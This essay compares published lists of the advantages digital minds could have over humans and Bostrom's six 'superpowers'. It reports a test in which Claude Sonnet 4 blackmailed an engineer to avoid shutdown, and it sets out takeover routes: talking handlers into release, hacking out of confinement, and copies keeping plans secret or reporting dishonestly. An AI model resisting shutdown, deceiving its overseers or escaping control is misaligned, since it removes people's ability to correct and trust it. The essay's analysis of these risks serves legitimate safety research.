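| Freedom from human biases (three entries) | Hardware strengthens it | Yes |

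Parallel capacity appears in both columns because a mind can't use extra processors to consider more things at once unless someone reorganises it. For a language model, that usually means a new and larger training run. Only serial speed and copying need no changes to the mind, and they are the advantages today's AI systems most clearly have.

Sotala's main concern about hardware was what he and others call hardware overhang. If the software for digital minds takes longer to develop than the hardware, there will be far more computing power than the first ones need, and they could use the surplus at once. He also argued that a pause in hardware progress would offer no lasting safety, because hardware is so far from its physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while Yudkowsky's figure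 for the brain was 2 × 10¹⁶.

The overhang has not happened quite as Sotala described it. Companies train each generation of models on about as much hardware as they can afford, so no large stock of computers sat idle before the software existed. But training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the company already has enough machines to run a huge number of copies. This has much the same effect.

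Sotala thought digital minds could be dangerous even without a sudden takeoff. They might stay weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software made them much more powerful. Groups of them might keep one another in check until something upset the balance. He thought arguments over whether an AI could become superintelligent within hours or weeks distracted people from these slower possibilities.

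### Changing what a model wants

Sotala wrote that a mind that modifies itself must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Engineers change today's models all the time without understanding them that well. Kutasov and colleagues describe an attempt to correct one fault in Claude. In a set of fictional tests, Claude could do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average.

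The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar cases in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When they used transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent. They got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth that size, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma but faced none itself.

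Training on transcripts that resembled the tests improved Claude's scores on those tests but not on separate audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audits as well. The same problem applies to Sotala's proposal that a mind should test modified copies before adopting a change to its motives. If the training resembles the tests, a copy can pass without being any better in other situations, so the tests need to be quite different from the training.

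The result of such training also depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual training in values. Two models given identical training in values could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. Writing for the team in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can edit a model's motivation far more than anyone can edit a person's, but they can't yet set it reliably.

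### Removing what a model knows

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it was about to make the model's parameters public and didn't want to hand out a better hacking tool. InternetUA reports that Moonshot cut this material from both the training text and the practice exercises, while trying to keep the model's general programming ability. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the gain.

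The likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which the released model kept. Constantin reports that it scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. More self-contained knowledge may be easier to remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text without harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of such knowledge, this cut the models' accuracy above random guessing by a third, and the models kept their useful abilities.

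Removing knowledge after training is harder. Roland and colleagues tested MaxEnt, a method meant to make a finished model forget a subject. When they then trained the model on harmful material, as an attacker might, it recovered nearly all of the lost ability, so MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without deleting it. O'Brien (2025) likewise reports that safeguards added after training have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of such training. Filtering the data before training held up better in the experiments by Roland and colleagues. This limits how far a mind could edit itself, because some changes would require it to relearn from the beginning.

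### Is intelligence intelligible?

Sotala connected the question of modifying minds to one that Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk and János Kramár had raised in 2010, which was whether intelligence has a compact theory behind it, as gravity does, or is a collection of separate tricks, like a Swiss army knife. If it is a collection of tricks, improving a mind could be slow, because each trick would need its own improvement. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had gone further and suggested that nobody might ever be able to derive a mind's overall behaviour from the rules its parts follow. Sotala noted that even then people could improve minds by systematically trying out related designs.

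That describes how AI companies work today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, which he considers almost unprecedented in the history of technology. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team once aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months. In 2025, Smith announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change. Kramár, who had helped to pose the question in 2010, was a co-author.

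Some researchers are more hopeful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and most of the neurons fired for one identifiable reason. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their largest models. Knowing what a neuron responds to is also only a first step towards knowing how to change it to make the model better at mathematics.

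### Joscha Bach and John Danaher

Readers can use Sotala's list to check, entry by entry, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's claim that organisations are already superhuman agents. An organisation can add people and reduce some biases through rules such as peer review, although group work creates new biases, such as groupthink. Sotala adds that organisations cannot benefit from any of the co-operative advantages. This is too strong, because companies do transfer skills through manuals and training courses, though much more slowly than software could.

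*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar objection, that organisations already improve themselves in the way people fear AI will. Organisations have been improving for centuries, but none has become vastly more capable than all the others combined. The fixed abilities of their human members are an obvious candidate for what holds them back, and an organisation made up of software would not have that limit.

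The phrase "Why it Does Not Matter" in the title of Bach's paper is the weakest part of his case. He may be right that AI will mostly make existing organisations stronger, as it has so far. But a difference in degree can still be decisive. A country has good reason to worry about a neighbour whose army is ten times the size of its own, even if the two armies are otherwise alike.

The legal scholar John Danaher assessed Sotala's paper in 2013, in a post that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published. Danaher called the claim that AIs would have decisive advantages over people the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and asked which other arguments rely on it. One is Good's intelligence explosion, which needs machines that are better than people at designing machines. Another is what he called the doomsday argument:

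1. If something is vastly more powerful than us and its goals conflict with ours, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any AI that surpasses us is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
3. Its goals are likely to conflict with ours.
4. So if we create such an AI, doom is likely to follow.

Sotala's list supports the second premise, but Danaher doubted some of the entries. He noted that some operations involved in intelligence may not run in parallel. He also suspected that self-interest might be a useful trick that any superintelligent machine would adopt, which would make perfect co-operation harder to achieve than it sounds. He pointed out that even ant colonies do not co-operate perfectly.

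He concluded that the list makes "a reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but is not enough by itself, because the advantages must also be of the right kind. An explosion requires advantages in self-improvement, while doom might need only advantages in power. He thought the doomsday argument was stronger, and the evidence since then supports him. Copying already works, but self-improvement depends on how easily a mind can be modified, and current models are weakest there. This weakness also makes the third premise more plausible, because developers who cannot reliably edit a model's goals cannot be sure those goals will agree with ours.

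## Two short lists: Muehlhauser and Salamon in 2012, Bostrom in 2014

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, wanted a list of advantages that would support an intelligence explosion. Their *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* came out in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. They cite Sotala's paper at the start of the list, which has seven entries and takes up about two pages. Bostrom (2014) gave a list of ten to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence*.

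### Muehlhauser and Salamon's seven

They put the advantages in this order:

- Increased computational resources. The human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, because a skull can hold only so many and a body can feed only so many. A machine could fill a warehouse.
- Communication speed. Axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 75 metres a second or less. Software can move to faster hardware.
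- Increased serial depth. Neurons fire so slowly that the brain cannot quickly do any computation that needs more than about 100 steps in a row.
- Duplicability. The first AI takes a great deal of research, but further copies are cheap.
- Editability. Engineers could change a digital mind in precise, repeatable ways, whereas nobody can do that to a person's brain.
- Goal coordination. A "copy clan", meaning a set of copies or near-copies with shared goals, would avoid some of the conflicts that limit groups of people.
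- Improved rationality. People lack consistent goals and fail to follow through on tedious plans, and a machine need not have either fault.

In their entry on computational resources, Muehlhauser and Salamon note that humans have about 3.5 times the brain size of chimpanzees, and that among humans brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.35. They offer these figures only as a rough indication of how much size might matter, and admit that the algorithms would have to change before a mind could make good use of a warehouse-sized brain.

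The entry on duplicability contains the best idea in the list. When a person takes a course, only one worker improves. If one AI becomes 10 percent better at earning money per dollar of hardware, its owner can replace all the other AIs with copies of it, and the whole population becomes 10 percent better. Eight such improvements in a row would more than double what the same computers produce. AI companies do this with every new version of a model.

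Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrate editability with an upload. Magnetic stimulation of part of the prefrontal cortex can improve a person's working memory by making groups of neurons more or less excitable. In an upload, an engineer could raise or lower that excitability by changing a number, so it seems plausible that some settings would improve the mind. A well-organised AI might be even easier to edit, through its source code.

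Of the listed advantages, improved rationality has held up worst. In 2012 the standard textbook model of an AI was an agent that calculates probabilities and picks the action with the best expected result. The leading systems of 2026 learned from human writing instead, and some of them overrate their own work much as people do.

### From a human-level AI to something better

The list has a particular job in Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument, which goes roughly like this:

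1. People are probably nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2002.
2. AIs at the human level would have the seven advantages as well, so in time they could surpass the whole of humanity, and not just any one person.
3. They would have a reason to try, because more ability and more resources help with almost any goal.
4. One of the things they could improve is AI. Once they are better at that than people are, each improvement helps them find the next.

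The list supports step 2 and lets the argument assume less than Good's did. Good began with a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything. Here the first AI need only match a human researcher, because copying and extra hardware provide the remaining advantage. A thousand equal minds with the same goals can get more research done than one, which partly answers Hall's point that a mind able to build its equal might never build anything better.

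The seven advantages would not all arrive at once. Copying would come before useful editing, and how soon copying mattered would depend on the cost of running the first human-level AI. If it needed the largest computer in the world, nobody could run a second copy until hardware became cheaper. This now looks like less of an obstacle, because the machines that train a model can then run a huge number of copies.

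### Bostrom's ten

Chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* lists five hardware advantages: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of internal communication, the number of elements, storage capacity, and a mixed entry on reliability, lifespan and sensors. The five software advantages are editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules, modalities and algorithms.

Bostrom's entry on speed is the source of the ten-million-to-one ratio between a processor's clock speed and a neuron's peak firing rate. He adds in an endnote that most neurons fire much more slowly than the 200 times a second he uses, and that a few unusual ones reach about 750 in short bursts.

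Bostrom uses signal speed to calculate how large a mind can be if any two of its parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. Axons carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, or 1.2 metres in ten milliseconds, so the parts of a biological brain can be at most 60 centimetres apart. A sphere of that width has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Electronic signals travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light, which allows a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

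The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain the size of human brains. A brain of about 1.3 litres is about eighty times smaller than Bostrom's limit, and about twenty times smaller than the limit at Muehlhauser and Salamon's lower speed of 75 metres a second. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom gives other reasons for the brain's size, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a large brain uses. He also mentions in another endnote that signals within the nervous system can take up to 100 milliseconds, so real brains work with longer delays than his example allows. The entry is better evidence about how large a machine could become than about what limits the size of human brains.

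On the number of computational elements, Bostrom repeats the comparison with chimpanzees and adds that a human brain is a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. Sperm whales have not developed technology, so brain size alone cannot explain what people can do.

On storage, he notes that people can hold four or five chunks of information in mind at once. Long-term memory is harder to measure. One estimate, from experiments on how fast people learn and forget, is about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Another assumes one bit per synapse and gives an upper bound of 10¹⁵ bits, a million times as much. A cheap phone stores far more than the lower figure and far less than the higher one.

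Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory would let a digital mind see relationships that people have to work out step by step. He cites experiments in which people learn categories defined by logical rules. They find even a rule with three or four conditions, such as "red, and either round or not large", very hard to learn from examples. But using the extra memory might take a lot of computation. A mind that considered every combination of the items in its working memory would have 32 to check with five items and about 10¹⁵ with fifty. A mind with a larger memory would need a better way to choose which combinations to consider.

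The mixed entry includes some biological limits that training cannot remove. Channels in the wall of an axon open at random, and in an axon thinner than about 0.1 micrometres this would be enough to set off false signals, which limits how thin a brain's wiring can be. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay after a few decades.

In an endnote, Bostrom makes one hardware comparison that favours the brain, on power use. The fastest supercomputer when he wrote, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 34 million billion operations a second, which is within the range of plausible estimates for a brain. It used 17.6 megawatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts, nearly a million times less.

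Memory sharing is the most original of Bostrom's software entries, compared with the 2012 list. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned. Bostrom adds that the copies must store what they know in a standard format. The first uploads would not do so because, as Hinton later explained, no two brains have matching connections.

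Bostrom notes in his entry on new modules that seeing feels easy and school geometry feels hard, although seeing takes far more computation. Vision feels easy because we have dedicated machinery for it. A digital mind with similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would find those subjects as easy as we find recognising a cup. The sense for code that Yudkowsky proposed is one example of such machinery.

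### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields, and he describes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At 10,000 times human speed, a four-hour afternoon would feel like four and a half years, enough to write a PhD thesis. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend drop a teacup and seeing it fall for several hours. He exaggerates, because a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would feel like a little over an hour. At a million times human speed, a light signal to the other side of the world would seem to take about 18 hours, roughly as long as the trip takes a human by plane, so very fast minds that work together would want to run in the same building.

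A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists now. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet like ours with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He warns that such a society need not be wise, and that it could invent almost anything and still destroy itself by getting one important question wrong.

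A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. This is Vinge's strong superhumanity, and Bostrom, like Vinge, has to explain it by analogy. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do but cannot do what we do, so the difference must lie in how our brains are organised. Some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise a simple tune. Likewise, there may be talents that no human has but that another mind could have with no more computing power than ours.

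Bostrom does not match the entries on his list to the three forms of superintelligence, but most entries fit one. Fast elements and fast communication fit speed superintelligence. Duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing fit collective superintelligence, and editability, new modules and perhaps storage fit quality superintelligence. The list supports the speed and collective forms better than the quality form. Anyone can check that transistors switch faster than neurons fire and that software is easy to copy, but the claim that better modules exist rests on analogy, and the list includes no method for finding them.

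This matters less to Bostrom because he thinks any of the forms could develop the technology to create the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" in his terms. Their direct reach differs. Speed helps most with long chains of steps, and having more minds helps most with work that can be divided. Some problems may be solvable only by a better mind, because their parts are too interdependent to solve and check separately.

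*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, argues that thinking faster is almost always more useful than having more people. A group has to divide the task and spend time communicating, and it can't make any single member faster. A group brings different points of view, but one fast mind could adopt them in turn. For example, a person at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people would find it only a little sooner than one.

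In the discussion below the post, a reader attacked MegaEarth. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed limited attention, since researchers in a field can read only so many papers and most discoveries go unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said the first experiments had needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires, but a publishable experiment a few years later was extremely difficult. The same researcher doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

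The two explanations have different consequences for digital minds. If researchers cannot keep up with one another's work, copies that share memories have a large advantage, since a discovery by one would reach them all within the hour. If the easy discoveries are gone, the copies would face the same harder problems we do, and a million times as many researchers would produce far less than a million times as much. The falling productivity of chip research suggests that the second effect is real, but it doesn't rule out the first.

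### Kept, added and dropped

| Advantage | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of steps | As "serial depth": about 100 steps in a row | 200 firings against 2 billion cycles a second, and about 100 steps in a second |
| Communication | 75 metres a second at most | 120 metres a second at most, against 300 million for light |
| Number of elements | 85 to 100 billion neurons | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion |
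| Storage | No entry | Four or five chunks in working memory, about a billion bits in long-term memory |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | No entry | An entry with no figures |
| Editability | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicability | Yes, with the 10 percent example | Yes, without it |
| Goal coordination | Yes, as a "copy clan" | Yes, as a "copy clan" |
| Memory sharing | Mentioned under duplicability, as copying a mind with its skills | A separate entry: a billion copies synchronise |
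| New modules | No entry | Yes |
| Improved rationality | Yes | No |

Bostrom kept six of the seven advantages in the 2012 list and added four. Three of the additions, storage, reliability and new modules, have precedents in Good, the Singularity Institute's list or Sotala. He dropped rationality and does not say why. It fits badly with the others because it describes how well a mind thinks, and a mind does not think well just because it runs on a computer, since a badly designed program can be as irrational as a person.

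The bigger difference is the lists' purpose. Muehlhauser and Salamon use theirs to explain why human-level AI might lead quickly to superintelligence, while Bostrom uses his to show how capable machines could eventually become. He says in an endnote that his argument holds even if some of the advantages are illusory, as long as one of them is large enough. That works for the claim that machines could one day outclass us, since their speed advantage might be enough, but it would not work for a claim about how soon, because a single slow step can hold up all the others. Bostrom takes up that question in his next chapter, where he sets a system's rate of improvement equal to the skilled effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He concludes that the rise from human level will probably be explosive.

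### What Bostrom credited

The two lists are very alike, but the citations are far from proof that Bostrom copied the earlier one. Both lists use the ratio of 3.5 between human and chimpanzee brains, mention a warehouse, and suggest changing how excitable an upload's neurons are.

Bostrom's ten entries have thirteen endnotes, all in the five hardware entries. One, on the remark that supercomputers can be the size of a warehouse or larger, refers the reader to Muehlhauser and Salamon. For the limit of 100 steps, Bostrom cites a 1982 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite the same paper, so he may have found it through them or known it already. The five software entries, which resemble the earlier lists most closely, have no citations. About ten years earlier, Bostrom had written that artificial minds are easy to copy, so he did not need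 anyone else's list for duplicability.

Bostrom gives earlier writers more credit for the three forms. He credits Vinge with the idea of a sped-up human mind, though he calls it "weak superintelligence" and Vinge's term in his 1993 talk was "weak superhumanity". For the claim that a millionfold speedup is physically possible, he cites a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky and a book by Drexler. Good had suggested the same factor for electronic parts in a 1959 lecture, which the bibliography omits, though it includes four of his other works. In the notes to this chapter, Bostrom cites Hanson's essay on uploads only for its seven-millimetre-tall robots, which could move 260 times as fast as a person.

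Bostrom credits Shulman eight chapters later, where he sets out the superorganism argument under Shulman's name and quotes him. He also revises the argument, writing that the members of a superorganism must be fully committed to a common goal, whether or not they are copies. Creating one therefore requires the ability to give several minds the same goal, which is part of the problem of controlling AI. The entry in chapter 3 presents shared goals as something that copies simply have, whereas the later account makes them depend on solving a hard problem first.

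Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's 2002 paper for the idea of a seed AI, not for its list of advantages. He does not cite Sotala's survey, and his notes mention Sotala only for a paper with Stuart Armstrong on how badly experts predict AI. If anything from the survey reached Bostrom's list, it may have come through Muehlhauser and Salamon, who cite it, or through conversation. Bostrom thanks Muehlhauser for detailed comments on the manuscript, and Salamon, Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky for long discussions. He says of his sources in general that "the influences are too many to fully document".

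## Bostrom's six superpowers: the advantages sorted by task

The ten advantages in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* are mostly properties of hardware and software. In chapter 6, Bostrom lists six tasks that a system with such advantages could perform in the world. He and Yudkowsky had each partly made this shift, from describing a system's properties to describing what it could do, during the previous decade.

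### Weapons, persuasion and cheesecake

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) lists eight ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. The list mixes properties, such as the ease of copying an artificial mind, with outcomes, such as faster progress in every field of technology. He expected inventions including cures for ageing and disease, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.

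Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might be unstoppable because of its planning ability and the technologies it could develop. It could kill its rivals, block their interference or persuade them to change their behaviour. Even one that could communicate only by text might talk its handlers into releasing it. As preliminary evidence, Bostrom cites a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky twice played an AI locked in a computer, each time typing messages to a volunteer who was sure that nothing could persuade him to let it out. Both volunteers gave in. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody else can tell what persuaded them.

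Planning, technology research and persuasion are three of the six tasks Bostrom listed in 2014. Copying plays no part in this argument. Bostrom notes that there could soon be very many artificial minds, but that it might be more efficient to put all the hardware into one. He does not explain what many minds could do that one could not.

In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky (2006) addressed a misunderstanding that makes such deeds hard to imagine. The word "intelligence", he wrote, makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, so they expect a superintelligent machine to be very good at chess and mathematics but no match for a politician. He argued that whatever the billionaire has more of, such as enthusiasm or social skill,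 is also in the brain, and that chimpanzees do not become chief executives. IQ tests measure small differences among people. The ability that took people to the Moon is one that all humans share and mice lack, and a machine with far more of it might also be far better than us at persuasion and long-term strategy.

He gave the same kind of answer to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, pointing out that guns did not grow on trees. Early humans had poor teeth and claws, and they beat lions by inventing ways of fighting that lions could not have foreseen. A lion listing the abilities that matter in a fight would have named teeth and claws, and any list of tasks that people write may likewise leave out the decisive one.

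Yudkowsky also warned against what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not mean the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would also have to want to bake them. Bostrom likewise separates ability from motive, covering what a superintelligence could do in chapter 6 and what it would want in chapter 7.

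### The six tasks

Bostrom chose tasks because he saw no useful way to measure a superintelligence on a single scale. Suppose that somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455. For people, an IQ score is informative because we know roughly how it relates to success at school and at work. For the AI we would have no such knowledge, and it might only have a bundle of tricks for answering IQ questions. He therefore listed the tasks that would matter most to a system trying to get its way, with the skills that each requires:

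- **Intelligence amplification** requires skill at AI programming, at research on improving minds, and at designing better ways for groups to find out what is true. A system that has it can make itself more intelligent.
- **Strategizing** requires planning, forecasting, setting priorities and working out how to improve the odds of reaching a distant goal. It lets a system achieve such goals and overcome intelligent opponents.
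- **Social manipulation** requires an understanding of people's psychology and skill at persuading them. A system could use it to recruit human helpers, to talk its way out of confinement or to sway governments and organisations.
- **Hacking** requires finding and exploiting security flaws. It would bring stolen money and computing power, a way out of confinement, and control of infrastructure or military robots.
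- **Technology research** requires designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and planning how to develop them. It could lead to powerful military forces, surveillance systems and the settlement of space.
- **Economic productivity** covers any skill that people pay for in intellectual work. It brings money, which buys influence, services and hardware.

The list has no entry for medicine or teaching, because Bostrom chose the tasks for their use in gaining power. The tasks also overlap. Programming is paid work, so a system that is good at intelligence amplification is also good at part of economic productivity. Bostrom then sketches how an AI might use these abilities to take control of the world, first in secret and then openly, and he advises readers not to dwell on the details.

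### How much better, and than whom

A system has a "superpower" if it "sufficiently excels" at one of the tasks. Bostrom explains what that means only near the end of the chapter, and the standard depends on the task. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, the system must be much better than the agents it is up against, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence or computer security experts. For the other three tasks, its abilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of the world combined. To have the technology research superpower, for example, an AI would have to out-invent every laboratory, company and university put together, not just any single laboratory.

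Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. This follows for the tasks with the combined standard, because two agents cannot each surpass everybody else put together. It does not obviously follow for the rest, since two rival AIs could both be far better at persuasion than anyone they talk to, and both could manipulate people at the same time. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for the book's 2014 online reading group, applies the combined standard to all six tasks. The conclusion then follows for all of them, but it is hard to say what the combined persuasiveness of eight billion people would be.

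Because the standard is relative, a system can lose a superpower without getting any worse. Suppose a company sells access to a model that finds security flaws better than any expert. If software makers use it to find and fix their own flaws, its advantage over defenders shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on how quickly people install the fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

### From one superpower to the rest

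An early AI would need to be good at mathematics and programming to get better at AI research, but it might be socially awkward. Bostrom argues that this imbalance would not last, because a system with the intelligence amplification superpower could give itself new mental modules, including ones for empathy and politics, and so gain the other five superpowers indirectly.

A system could also start with a different superpower. Bostrom's example is a system that is good only at strategy, which could arrange for human AI researchers to choose it as the project to improve. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a very persuasive system could talk researchers into helping it, and that one good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them. In all of these cases somebody still has to do the AI research, so they are different ways of obtaining intelligence amplification.

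The British AI researcher Wilks (2019) found it odd to conclude that one form of superintelligence, such as a vastly sped-up mind, could create the others. Vinge's dog example supports his doubt, since a fast dog would never learn to improve its own brain. But the objection is weaker for a sped-up human mind, because human researchers already make progress in AI at ordinary speed. It is strongest for narrow systems. Bostrom thought that an engineering AI might not get far without other abilities, because it would have to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave in real conditions, handle unexpected faults and obtain its materials.

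He also thought that building a machine with any one of the superpowers probably requires solving the whole problem of general intelligence. If so, the superpowers might arrive together because they all come from general intelligence, without any of them producing the others. The language models of 2026 fit this explanation better. The same network writes programs, finds security flaws, drafts plans and argues with people, and it did not have to build itself a module for conversation. It is better at some of these tasks than others, though.

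Bostrom's argument also depends on having enough time and no rivals. He defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability above which a patient agent that took care to avoid extinction and had no opponents could eventually settle much of the reachable universe. He thinks humanity is already above this level, and that even people with stone axes may have been. So if indirect reach is all that matters, the six superpowers are within our reach too. An AI with one of them would get ahead only if it acquired the others before people or other AIs could respond. Bostrom accepts this and says it is the main reason the speed of the transition to superintelligence matters. The task list doesn't help estimate that speed, which depends on properties such as how fast the machine thinks and how many copies can run.

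### Matching properties to tasks

Bostrom did not connect his two lists entry by entry. This table makes the connections for five of the main properties:

| Task | Serial speed | Parallel capacity | Copying | Goal coordination | Editability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Shorter rounds of research | Larger, more able models | More researchers | Findings go to the whole group | Makes the task possible |
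| Strategizing | Time to check more plans | More considerations at once | Little | Plans stay secret and on course | Better planning methods |
| Social manipulation | Time to prepare each reply | A fuller picture of the listener | Many conversations at once | One consistent story | Versions for different audiences |
| Hacking | Attacks before defenders react | More code in view at once | More attempts | Joint attacks without leaks | A better sense for code |
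| Technology research | Faster thought between experiments | Larger designs in view | Many approaches at once | Honest reports of dead ends | New modules for new fields |
| Economic productivity | More work from each copy | Larger jobs | More workers | Less supervision | Better workers throughout |

Serial speed helps most when the system is racing an opponent. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. If finding the flaw takes a person a day, a system a hundred times as fast needs less than 15 minutes. In conversation, speed is useful mainly between replies, as it was for Vinge's prisoner. In technology research and much of AI research, fast thinkers still have to wait for experiments, which was the weak point of Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Speed also lets each copy do more paid work in a day, though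 running more copies would often have the same effect.

Extra parallel capacity lets a mind take more into account, but it may improve planning only a little. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a planner that examined every sequence of moves would need 35 times as much computing for each further move it looked ahead. A thousand times as much computing would let it look not quite two moves further. A standard method of skipping moves that cannot affect the result reduces the factor from 35 to about six, and the same increase then lets the planner look almost four moves further. Plans in politics or war are harder because nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. Capacity helps more directly with hacking and engineering, because a mind that has two distant parts of a program in view can notice a flaw in how they interact. For paid work, capacity matters when a job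 is too large for one person to follow.

Copying helps with five of the six tasks. In hacking, an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on a computer system had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time. Copies of a single model would do worse than that, because they tend to try the same things and fail in the same places. In research, as with the Navier–Stokes problem, copies can work on opposite answers at the same time, and a persuader with ten thousand copies can hold ten thousand conversations at once. Hanson's argument about the lawyer applies to economic productivity. Strategizing gains least, because a thousand copies can write a thousand plans, but someone has to choose the best one, and if the original is a poor judge of plans, so are its copies.

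Goal coordination matters most for a plan that has to stay secret. If each of a hundred people has a 1 percent chance of giving a plan away, it stays secret only 37 percent of the time, whereas copies that fully share a goal would have no reason to betray it. A shared goal would also help copies attack together or tell everyone the same story. A business run by copies would need fewer supervisors and auditors, and in research no copy would hide a failed experiment to protect its career. All these benefits depend on the copies sharing a goal, and Vaid's experiments suggest that today's copies do not reliably give honest reports.

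Editability makes intelligence amplification possible, which in turn helps with the other tasks. An engineer who finds a better way of planning, or adds something like the sense for code that Yudkowsky imagined, can give it to every copy. Muehlhauser and Salamon's worker who becomes 10 percent better is an economic example. Developers can also adjust a model's manner to suit an audience. But such changes may take hold only in situations that resemble the training, as with Claude's fictional dilemmas.

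### What happened to copying

Self-improvement appears on both kinds of list. The Singularity Institute's ten advantages include recursive self-enhancement, Sotala made self-improvement one of his four groups, and Bostrom's six tasks begin with intelligence amplification. The word covers both a property, editability, which means that someone can change the software, and the skill of knowing which changes to make. An AI could have either without the other. It might be able to read and rewrite every number in its own memory without knowing which to change, or it might be an excellent researcher with no access to its own weights. Such a researcher might still improve a different AI, which would count as intelligence amplification because Bostrom's description of the skill covers raising "a system's" intelligence, not only the AI's own.

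Bostrom's six tasks don't include copying or goal coordination. These properties bring power only through what the minds do with them, so they count only by improving performance on the six tasks. Bostrom does discuss copying when he imagines a very large group of minds no smarter than people. He thinks such a group might have the economic productivity superpower without being able to strategize.

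This affects how one should judge a particular model. Suppose a model does ordinary office work exactly as well as a competent employee. One copy has no superpower, and a test of that copy would show nothing remarkable, but enough copies might produce more than the rest of the economy. The difference is the number of machines available to run the model, which does not appear in any of the rows.

### What sorting by task changed

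Performance on a task can be tested. Epoch AI can grade models on its own staff's work, and Moonshot can score its models on hacking, but there is no comparable test of how "editable" a mind is. Skill at a task is also more directly connected to power. A system that can break into any bank is obviously dangerous, whereas explaining why a fast mind might be dangerous requires saying what it would do with its speed.

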